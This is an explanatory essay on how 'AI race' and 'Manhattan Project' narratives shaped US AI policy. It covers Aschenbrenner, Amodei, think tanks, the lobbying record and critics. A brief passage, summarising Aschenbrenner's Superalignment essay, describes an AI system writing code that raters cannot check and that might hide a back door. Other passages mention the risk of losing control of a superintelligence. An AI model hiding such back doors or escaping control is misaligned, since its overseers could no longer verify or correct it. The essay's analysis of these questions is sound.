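# How AI Race and Manhattan Project Narratives Influence AI Policy, and Whether Counter-Arguments Work

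## What the two narratives say and how they reached policymakers

Since about 2017, American politicians, defence officials and technology executives have described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race against China. In this race narrative, countries, chiefly the United States and China, compete for a lead in AI that the winner will keep, so slowing down means losing. More recently, some of the same people have argued that the United States should build advanced AI through a new Manhattan Project. This analogy compares AI development with the secret American programme of 1942 to 1946 that built the atomic bomb, usually to argue for a state-led crash effort. People often make the two arguments together, but they can hold either one without the other.

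Much of the confusion about both narratives comes from conflating three questions: whether a race exists, whether people say it exists, and whether saying so changes what governments do. Countries can race without announcing it, and officials can talk of a race for years while the supposed rival is pursuing other goals. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written in November 2017, already separated the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of an actual race.

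### The race narrative, claim by claim

The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." This is good advice only if four things are true.

The race narrative requires a rival who is trying to win. Jacob Helberg, who sat on a congressional commission on China and advised the head of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024).

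A race also needs a finish line, and the usual candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, so that one system could draft a contract, debug a program and plan an experiment. Definitions vary. Helberg's commission set the line higher, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, at systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Some scholars hold that AGI is already here. If they are right, the world has crossed one version of the line without anybody winning, and the finish line has to be superintelligence. That means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, such as a system that did better research than any laboratory and planned better than any general staff. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*,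 suggest it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

The first to finish must also win a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. Rendall and colleagues report the worry that AI might confer such a lead if it could find every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or run a missile shield that stopped every missile, because either ability would cancel the other side's nuclear deterrent. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence.

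Finally, the race narrative assumes that slowing down would put a country at a disadvantage. This is the claim lobbyists use day to day. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, gives the example of OpenAI, which has opposed rules on training AI with copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China.

If winning the race brings no lasting advantage, it is ordinary competition. When a rival can copy a breakthrough within months, finishing first gains a lead of only a few months, and a short pause gives up about as much. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) supports this point by noting that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three even as Washington tightened its limits on chip sales.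 Believers in a decisive advantage answer that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI helps build better AI, which builds better AI again, would turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, think the early stages of that loop are arguably already visible in the work that coding agents do inside AI companies. A good part of the geopolitical disagreement therefore depends on the technical questions of how far AI can speed up AI research and how quickly rivals can copy the results.

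### What the Manhattan Project analogy adds

The race narrative is compatible with almost any policy presented as a way to move faster, from tax breaks to looser planning rules. The Manhattan Project analogy is more specific because it adds a single technical goal, state direction, secrecy, and wartime urgency.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a programme might work, reports that people in the Silicon Valley AI scene had discussed the idea for years before the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner brought it to a wide audience with an essay in June 2024. A few months before the essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had raised the issue of secrecy, worrying that American AI laboratories were poorly guarded against Chinese spies (Fortune, 2024). The parallel was with Los Alamos, the laboratory where Soviet agents stole the secrets of the atomic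 bomb.

People who invoke the Manhattan Project rarely adopt all four parts of it. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science. The White House order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It also directs the Energy Department to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields from fusion to advanced manufacturing, and to bring in companies, universities and foreign partners. The programme keeps the urgency and much of the state direction, but drops the single goal and most of the secrecy.

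The analogy can also be used to claim, without proof, that a rival is pursuing AGI. According to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in government money. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme (Kanchwala, 2026, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*).

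### Frames, counter-frames and securitisation

Scholars of communication would call both stories frames, meaning ways of presenting an issue that select some of its features and so suggest a cause, a judgement and a remedy. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day that Trump took office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the model showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung" American companies. Sacks focused on a rival's success, which suggested deregulation as the remedy. Another observer could have described the same model as the work of engineers getting by on few chips, without drawing any lesson about regulation.

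Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, in 2021 and 2023. One of the three main debates they found centred on whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. The race narrative is one way to argue for speeding it up.

A counter-frame is a rival presentation of an issue, meant to weaken the effect of the first. An early example in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the perception of a race endangered each country more than falling behind did, because it would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. In June 2026, Cambridge University's AI & Geopolitics Project published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), an anthology that argues against seeing AI competition as zero-sum.

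Securitisation, a term from international relations, means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* shows how much policy can depend on this framing. A government that expects a war fought with AI weapons has good reason to keep its best systems even from friendly third countries, which might leak chips or harbour spies. The case for withholding them is much weaker if the same government sees AI as a resource to secure for its economy, like oil.

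### Which race?

People who agree that there is an AI race may mean different things by it. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), the defence analysts Kahl and Mitre complained that Washington pictures a sprint to AGI, and instead counted five contests. Four are races in the usual sense, and the other is a race to the bottom on safety, which they want both countries to avoid.

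The race to AGI is a contest between laboratories to build the most capable system. In the race for military use, a country can have the best model and still lag because its defence ministry buys software slowly. Kahl and Mitre think China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry gives it a structural advantage here. The race for economic adoption is about getting AI into factories, hospitals and banks. China installs more industrial robots than any other country. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026) describes Chinese developers as competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products, while American companies invest heavily in data centres in the hope of AGI. The race for world market share is over whose chips, models and technical standards other countries build on. Sacks said America has won this race if 80 percent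 of the world uses American technology.

Of the four contests, only the race to AGI has anything like a finish line, and people dispute where it is. Market share can change hands every few years, and countries can still adopt AI after others have. The strict race narrative, which assumes a permanent winner, therefore fits the race to AGI much better than the other three contests.

The two views of the race also lead to opposite policies on some issues. People who believe in a decisive race to AGI will want to deny China advanced chips, while those who want market share may prefer to sell them so that Chinese developers stay dependent on American hardware. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), a critical history by a researcher who studies the narrative, associates the first view with the Biden administration and the second with Sacks and other Trump officials,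 although both groups said they were trying to win the race.

### From China's 2017 plan to an American commission

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that Chinese scholars once had to master. In May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China, where the authorities reportedly banned live coverage. Two months later China's State Council, its cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called the AlphaGo victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that prompted the United States to start a space programme in 1957. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), observes that the phrase encouraged Americans to project their own memory of national mobilisation onto China.

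The plan itself reads less like the start of a race. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by specialists on Chinese technology policy, it sets three goals. China's AI was to be in step with advanced levels elsewhere by 2020, some of it was to lead the world by 2025, and China was to be the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The financial targets are for industry, with core AI businesses to grow from more than 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030. The State Council also promised laws, ethical norms and safety assessment, and conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan joined a boom that had already started. As an example, the translators' companion analysis, DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), mentions advertisements on the Shanghai metro for English lessons taught by AI.

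Boine rightly stresses that the plan never named the United States, and that other governments were publishing AI strategies at the time, Canada first. But the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted a "first-mover advantage", so American readers did not invent the rivalry. They added the idea of a finish line. The plan's goals describe a broad industrial and scientific build-up, with no single machine to complete and no date by which a country must win or lose.

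Americans responded quickly. The consultancy Booz Allen and a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, sponsored an article in The Atlantic that described the United States as on the verge of a contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook testified to the Senate after a scandal over users' data, he warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. That October, Wired published "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All".

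In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In the *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that opened its March 2021 final report, Schmidt and vice chair Robert Work wrote, "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They described a contest of values as well as technology, asked for $40 billion for federal AI research and perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip-making, and wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

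The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was milder on several points than its reputation suggests. *Chapter 9*, the summary of its strategy, says China has a reasonable chance of overtaking the United States within a decade. But it also says the commission does not want a state-directed economy, warns against cutting all research ties, and proposes a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on science and technology. The commission used the race narrative but not the Manhattan Project one. It argued for leadership in a broad technological competition, and its argument did not depend on anyone reaching AGI first.

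AGI became central to the debate after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Transformer, members of the Biden administration adopted the ideas that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate. In November 2024, Helberg's commission, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, asked Congress for a Manhattan Project for AGI. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and the Genesis Mission followed that November. By spring 2026 Washington and Beijing were weighing official talks on AI, but Trump was still using the language of a race, declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" that September.

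Three camps disagree about the race narrative. The first holds that the rivalry is real and the winner would gain a lasting advantage, so the United States should race, perhaps through a state-run crash project. The second sees the race as a story that companies and officials promoted because they benefit from it. The third accepts that the rivalry is real but thinks racing makes everyone less safe, including the winner. The camps disagree largely about facts. They dispute how far the race narrative has spread, who spreads it, and whether it changes what governments do. They also dispute whether China is in fact racing towards superintelligence, whether a counter-message can change the minds of voters or officials, and whether earlier technology races, including the one for the bomb, went the way people at the time described them.

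## The case for racing and for a state-led crash project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most complete argument for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him that April over an alleged leak. He disputes the allegation. The essays lead up to a government-led AGI effort he calls "The Project", and most steps in the argument depend on the one before.

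### From trend lines to a crash project

Aschenbrenner starts from two trends that together amount to roughly a tenfold gain a year. AI companies had been putting about three times more computing power into their best models each year, and better algorithms were getting about three times more out of it. By his comparison, OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4) in four years, and a second jump of that size would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The estimate is loose, with an expected gain over four years of three to six orders of magnitude (a thousandfold to a millionfold), according to Oscar's summary of the series for the Effective Altruism Forum.

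The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which companies could run hundreds of millions of automated researchers and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. AGI would then become superintelligence almost immediately.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what that would mean in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, well dug in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, in areas such as guided munitions and night sights. If superintelligent researchers could do a century of military research in under ten years, a lead of one to three years might give a similar advantage. But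 Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the example applies to China only if superintelligence could also disable a nuclear arsenal. Aschenbrenner thinks that is likely, perhaps with swarms of mouse-sized drones that find and sabotage the launchers, but James Fearon disputes it.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated China's models as level with those of second-tier American laboratories at best, but he thought China could catch up by building faster and by stealing. It could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, at two to three times the cost for the same performance, and in ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought America's real advantage lay in its algorithms, and that the laboratories' security was so weak that Chinese spies could steal the algorithms. *America's Superintelligence Project* goes further and calls it almost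 certain that the Chinese Communist Party has penetrated every leading American laboratory.

Aschenbrenner worries about China winning the AI race because he fears that AI would let a dictatorship become permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order or join a coup. In his view, obedient robot forces and AI systems that check every citizen for disloyalty would end that dependence. He wants to keep political systems that can correct their mistakes because, he says, he doesn't know what the right values are. His argument therefore doesn't depend on Western values being right.

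He expects no treaty to prevent any of this. In the 1980s the superpowers could cut their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country could win the race by cheating. He therefore wants the democracies to get well ahead first and bargain afterwards. Once China could see that it had lost, Washington would promise not to interfere in its affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on the technology's spread.

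In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that the government should be in charge. He doubts that any company could keep out Chinese intelligence by itself, and he thinks it reckless to let a chief executive command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. He would accept an arrangement short of nationalisation, in which the laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, with a few hundred core researchers moved to a secure site. He also wants less secrecy than the Manhattan Project, which was hidden even from the vice president, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials.

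### Racing as an alliance

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a related proposal in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by itself, since it helps with propaganda and surveillance as readily as with anything else. His proposed "entente" of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The allies would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer its benefits to a widening circle of countries that supported them. Eventually, he argued, even their worst adversaries would do better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

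Aschenbrenner wants an alliance too, modelled on the secret wartime agreement by which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the bomb. He and Amodei differ mainly over who builds the technology. Amodei asks for close cooperation between governments and private companies, and doesn't propose a merged national laboratory. He also makes weaker claims about the lead, which he says could be temporary, and calls the strategy his "current guess". The physicist Max Tegmark, who attacked the strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reported that the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, was also calling it an "entente".

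The case for racing can also be made without assuming superintelligence. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers four fields that AI is already changing: the norms of warfare, the power of states over their citizens, human genetics, and catastrophic risk. It rates the chances of cooperation with China as low or negligible in the first three and medium-low in the last. It argues that if bargaining will not work, near-equality is dangerous, because evenly matched rivals will each lower their standards to get ahead, and that the United States should therefore seek "decisive technical superiority". Such superiority looks hard to keep, however, since in CNAS's own account of the Cold War, America's nuclear lead soon gave way to decades of stalemate.

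### Three projects with one name

People who call for a new Manhattan Project may want quite different things. Some want a programme to build AGI, and that programme would fail if a rival built AGI first. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked in 2024 for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and Aschenbrenner's Project has the same aim.

Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in Politico in May 2023, more than a year before Aschenbrenner's essays. A safety project would produce knowledge of how to control advanced AI, which weakens the case for secrecy. A racing country has to guard its results, but it gains if its rivals learn to control their own systems. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the devices that hinder unauthorised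 use of a nuclear weapon. They oppose racing but favour safety research even by one country alone, because other countries would probably adopt whatever worked.

The third proposal is public investment in science, computing and energy. In *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, published by CSIS, Major General Jake Kwon and the defence scholar Benjamin Jensen argue that the Army's role in the original project was to build and protect the places where scientists worked. Under General Leslie Groves, it built whole towns at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years, and its counterintelligence officers watched the sites and vetted the workers. Kwon and Jensen want the Army to play a similar role for AI. Reserve and National Guard engineers could help build data centres and power plants for short periods, and teams of cyber and counterintelligence specialists could help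 companies keep spies out. The Army could also train soldiers to use AI and to wire data centres.

Kwon and Jensen's proposal is very different from Aschenbrenner's Project. They write that the effort will not depend on one breakthrough or one laboratory, and they want the security teams to manage what adversaries perceive to avoid speeding up an arms race. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away could support all of it. Using the phrase "Manhattan Project" therefore does not always mean supporting a crash programme for AGI.

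### Description or rhetoric?

Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take charge of AGI whether or not anyone likes the idea. He calls this main claim "not normative, but descriptive", whereas critics often treat the race narrative as a device for getting money or avoiding regulation. He compares AGI to the atomic bomb, which the government was also slow to pursue. Officials at first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research, and the American uranium committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months in 1941, before the full-scale effort began that December. He remembers a similar shift in early 2020, when officials dismissed the danger of Covid, but within weeks the country shut down and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. CNAS makes a similar descriptive claim, that the competition for AI dominance is already under way and cannot be avoided.

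Aschenbrenner's most important point, though, was a forecast rather than an observation. He wrote about what would follow "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI, and proposed acting on the assumption that it would. That may be sensible planning, but the forecast can be checked against evidence about what China is actually trying to build.

Judging by his concessions, other evidence should sway him too. He allows that ordinary regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly, so proof that AI cannot speed up AI research very much would remove much of the case for a crash project. Kannegieter (2024) challenged this part of the argument in Lawfare, writing that the claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The case against treaties also assumes that a few months' lead is decisive. If it is not, countries gain less by cheating and arms control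 becomes easier. A working agreement with Beijing would weaken CNAS's case.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the blogger Philipp Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's predictions with specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. He notes that the US government has loosened its export controls (limits on selling specified goods abroad, here advanced chips), where Aschenbrenner expected a security crackdown. For example, it has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Aschenbrenner expected The Project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, so his deadline has not passed.

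Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in some of his forecasts. In *Parting Thoughts*, he admits that he has almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong, and he mentions a leveraged bet on Nvidia in early 2023. By 2026, he was running a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, that invests in companies developing AI, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a profile on Kris Yotam's wiki. These investments suggest that he believes his forecasts, but they also give him a reason to want AI spending to continue.

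Amodei's emphasis has shifted. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he calls it "deeply unclear" whether our political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will give them. According to The Decoder, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Later in the year, he called for companies to pace the development of frontier AI.

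### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner argues that a big lead would make America stronger and AI safer. The safety claim ought to appeal to people who fear AI more than they fear China.

In *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner explains why safety would need time. Companies train their models partly by having people rate the answers, which teaches the model to produce what raters approve of. The method fails when the raters can't judge the work. If an AI system wrote a million lines of code in a language it had just invented, for example, nobody could tell whether the code hid a back door. Aschenbrenner is optimistic that researchers will find better methods, with a lot of help from AI systems only somewhat smarter than people. But an intelligence explosion might leave them less than a year. At some point the developers would have to delay the next model or move much of their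 computing power from capability to safety.

If they needed a six-month pause, a country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead afterwards, but a country with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. Its leaders would not pause if they believed that second place meant permanent subjection.

Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes a government that wants to stop. They note that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals its makers intended. They also doubt that the United States could win the race without provoking China into a preventive war. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" at the start. And if the United States did win, an American dictator could also use its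 monopoly on superintelligence.

They quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. Schmidt and Wang, both prominent advocates of competing with China, see the same danger.

A lead in AI is also hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues, discussing the risk of war, observe that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. A government that doesn't know how far ahead it is can't know how many months it can give up without losing its lead, and a nervous government will assume it can't give up any.

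Aschenbrenner's best reply, in *The Project*, is that competing American companies cannot use a national lead to pause, because any company that pauses loses ground to the others. They would have to coordinate, and a single government-led project could order all of them to wait while protecting their work from theft. He could add that refusing to race does not make China stop, so the realistic alternative to a large lead may be a small one.

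The reply is convincing about competition between companies, so it does not support deregulating them and letting them race one another, a policy politicians often defend as a way to beat China. It also leaves open whether those in the lead would choose to put safety first. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that no laboratory had shown much willingness to sacrifice other goals for safety, and that he was not confident a government project would handle these trade-offs competently. A lead allows time for a pause, but someone still has to order it, and his plan does not specify in advance which warning signs would require one.

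The lead may also already be too small. If the Asia Society is right that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk to two or three months, the United States is close to the situation where Aschenbrenner saw "no margin at all for safety".

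## The case that the race story was built by those who gain from it

Aschenbrenner treats the AI race as a fact that Washington has been slow to notice. Other writers think Americans largely invented the race. They argue that the people who tell the story gain from it, and that the story may come true if enough officials act on it. Any one of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

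In their 2018 paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thought talk of an AI race partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China setting itself ambitious goals. But they argued that the talk is dangerous even if nobody is seriously racing, because it discourages the patient work of agreeing how to use AI and could set off a real race. They warned that a real race would lead developers to cut corners on safety, make conflict more likely, and give any winner an alarming amount of power. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of AI guidelines, adopted their distinction between race talk and a real race. It holds that the race makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely, whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

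Ó hÉigeartaigh has since made a stronger claim about a more specific story, in which China is racing the United States to superintelligence and intends to use it to gain lasting dominance. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", his chapter in Rangeley and Fairfax's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, he concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

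That claim is narrower than the chapter's title suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh can accept that the rivalry in China's 2017 plan was real, because he disputes the idea of a finish line and the claim that China is racing toward it. To refute him, someone would have to show that Chinese leaders are committed to reaching superintelligence first.

### Who told the story, and what they wanted

Facebook adopted the race story early as an argument against being broken up. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April 2018, an Associated Press photographer captured his notes, which included a reply to proposals to split up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies." A year later Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said people worried about the power of American technology companies should remember that the Chinese ones "are not going to be broken up."

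Both remarks appear in the account accompanying the AI Now Institute's timeline of race rhetoric. The institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, argues that this rhetoric had grown from a "sporadic talking point" into an institution by 2023. For example, when Congress's AI commission closed in October 2021, its chair, Eric Schmidt, and another of its leaders, Ylli Bajraktari, started a privately funded successor with the same goals, the Special Competitive Studies Project. It was named after a 1956 Rockefeller study of Cold War strategy.

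Lobbyists had meanwhile shifted from commercial arguments to national security ones. In September 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper arguing that a set of antitrust bills endangered national security. Twelve former senior defence officials made much the same case in a letter, and Politico then found that all of them had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. President Biden had already rejected this argument in his order on competition that July, which called for meeting foreign monopolies with more competition rather than tolerating domestic ones.

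The most detailed attempt to name the storytellers is "When the Chips Are Down" (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu's article for Transformer, which draws on it, follows the narrative from 2017 to the spring of 2026 through advertisements, lobbying papers and testimony to Congress. The tellers wanted different things:

| Who invoked China | What they wanted |
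|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI |
| Anthropic | Tighter export controls on chips |
| Nvidia | Looser export controls on chips |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | The defeat of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill |
| American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds | No "patchwork" of state AI laws |
| OpenAI | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |

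Anthropic and Nvidia both cite China as the rival but ask for opposite policies. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, wants those developers to have less computing power. The two companies can't both be right about how to beat China, but each proposes a policy that suits its own business.

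Scale AI's newspaper advertisement about the "AI War" carried a scannable code that led to a letter from Alexandr Wang with a five-point plan for winning. Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country quickest to put new technology to military use would win. Scale was appealing to a customer, the Defense Department, which awarded it a $249 million deal in 2022. Michael Kratsios, a former Scale managing director, later became one of Trump's chief technology officials.

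In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI warns of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". By Transformer's count, the document mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal. OpenAI's public summary says Americans need protection from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy".

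The count is less damning than it sounds, though, because OpenAI's submission opens by quoting Trump's own order, which had already made America's "global dominance" in AI official policy. By 2025 companies were both teaching officials the race narrative and repeating it back to them, which makes it harder to say who was persuading whom.

Sam Altman's reported 2017 claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" is better evidence, because it was a factual claim that officials could look into. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that one of them concluded the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

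### Why the story was easy to believe

Companies told the race story because it served their commercial interests, but that doesn't explain why so many people believed it. In a 2024 article in *Big Data & Society*, Kerry McInerney attributes this belief partly to racial stereotypes. McInerney argues that talk of an AI arms race revives the "Yellow Peril", an older Western tradition of portraying East Asians as a threat to civilisation, with Chinese technology as the new menace. A review by He and Heeks of writing about an "AI cold war" found related criticism that the phrase exaggerates the threat from China, serves technology firms and defence contractors, and encourages militarisation.

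Stereotypes cannot be the whole explanation, since Americans told much the same story about the Soviet Union. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compare the reaction to DeepSeek's model in January 2025 with the reaction to Sputnik. Within days of its release, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was talking of AI's "Sputnik moment". McInerney's argument is more convincing about details, such as why Americans so readily assume that Chinese society is uniform and obedient. AI Now gives an example from privacy debates, where lobbyists described Chinese companies as free to use anyone's data although China was passing more and more data protection laws.

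### What AI safety researchers added

The early race narrative was about markets, armies and scientific prestige. The idea that the race had a finish line came largely from people who worried that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They contributed the three ideas that members of the Biden administration later adopted: "short timelines" to AGI, a "fast takeoff" once it arrived, and a decisive strategic advantage for whoever had it first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*.

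Anyone who believes all three will conclude that it matters enormously who gets to AGI first. None of them mentions China, but in Washington it was the obvious rival. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, the concern in 2021 and 2022 was at first that anyone might misuse advanced AI, but it then narrowed to one authoritarian state that might misuse it or reach AGI before the United States.

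The ideas spread as people moved between institutions. Jason Matheny had researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and later worked at Schmidt's commission. Transformer, citing Wired, reports that he was one of several people behind the October 2022 export controls whose careers overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research centre. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers.

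Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded both CSET and the RAND Corporation. It also paid for the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation had links to AI companies as well. It had given OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

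The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which is edited by Hashim, one of Liu's co-authors. It supports the Tarbell Center too, where Liu is a resident journalist. The article discloses the funding. Liu names the foundation among those who appear to have shaped Biden's policy, even though the funding could be a reason to go easy on it. The article could also be biased in the opposite direction, since many people in AI safety fear a race and would welcome evidence that it is needless.

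This history doesn't fit well with the idea that the story was built for profit. A foundation that gives its money away doesn't profit from selling chips. Its grantees gained influence, but their belief that AGI was coming and would be dangerous also gave them a reason to say what they said. Shared employers and grants show how the ideas could have reached officials, but not that officials would have chosen differently without them.

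The race narrative did not depend on these ideas for long, either. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration still described AI as a race, but for world market share.

### Can a self-serving story be true?

A company can profit from a claim that is true. Wang's letter to Trump warned of China's surging AI capabilities, and his company, Scale, stood to gain from the alarm. But the Asia Society, which thinks Washington has misdiagnosed the race, also finds that China's best models have been catching up.

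Other self-serving claims have held up less well. Sandberg's contrast with China soon weakened, because Beijing toughened antitrust enforcement against its own tech giants, including Alibaba and Tencent. In 2026 the head of the American Edge Project suggested that Beijing was trying to talk Americans into "handcuffing ourselves" over data centres. Capelouto (2026) reports in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* that experts find it far-fetched that China is meaningfully driving opposition to data centres. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, thinks Chinese state media are merely exploiting an argument Americans were already having.

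So a teller's interest is a reason to check a claim, but only checking can settle whether it is true. Some of these claims are very hard for outsiders to check. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology lobby with earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats and had privileged access to information. The comparison fits claims about AGI particularly well, because a senator can look up China's antitrust fines but has to rely heavily on the laboratories to learn how close they are to AGI. Those laboratories are also asking for money and lighter rules.

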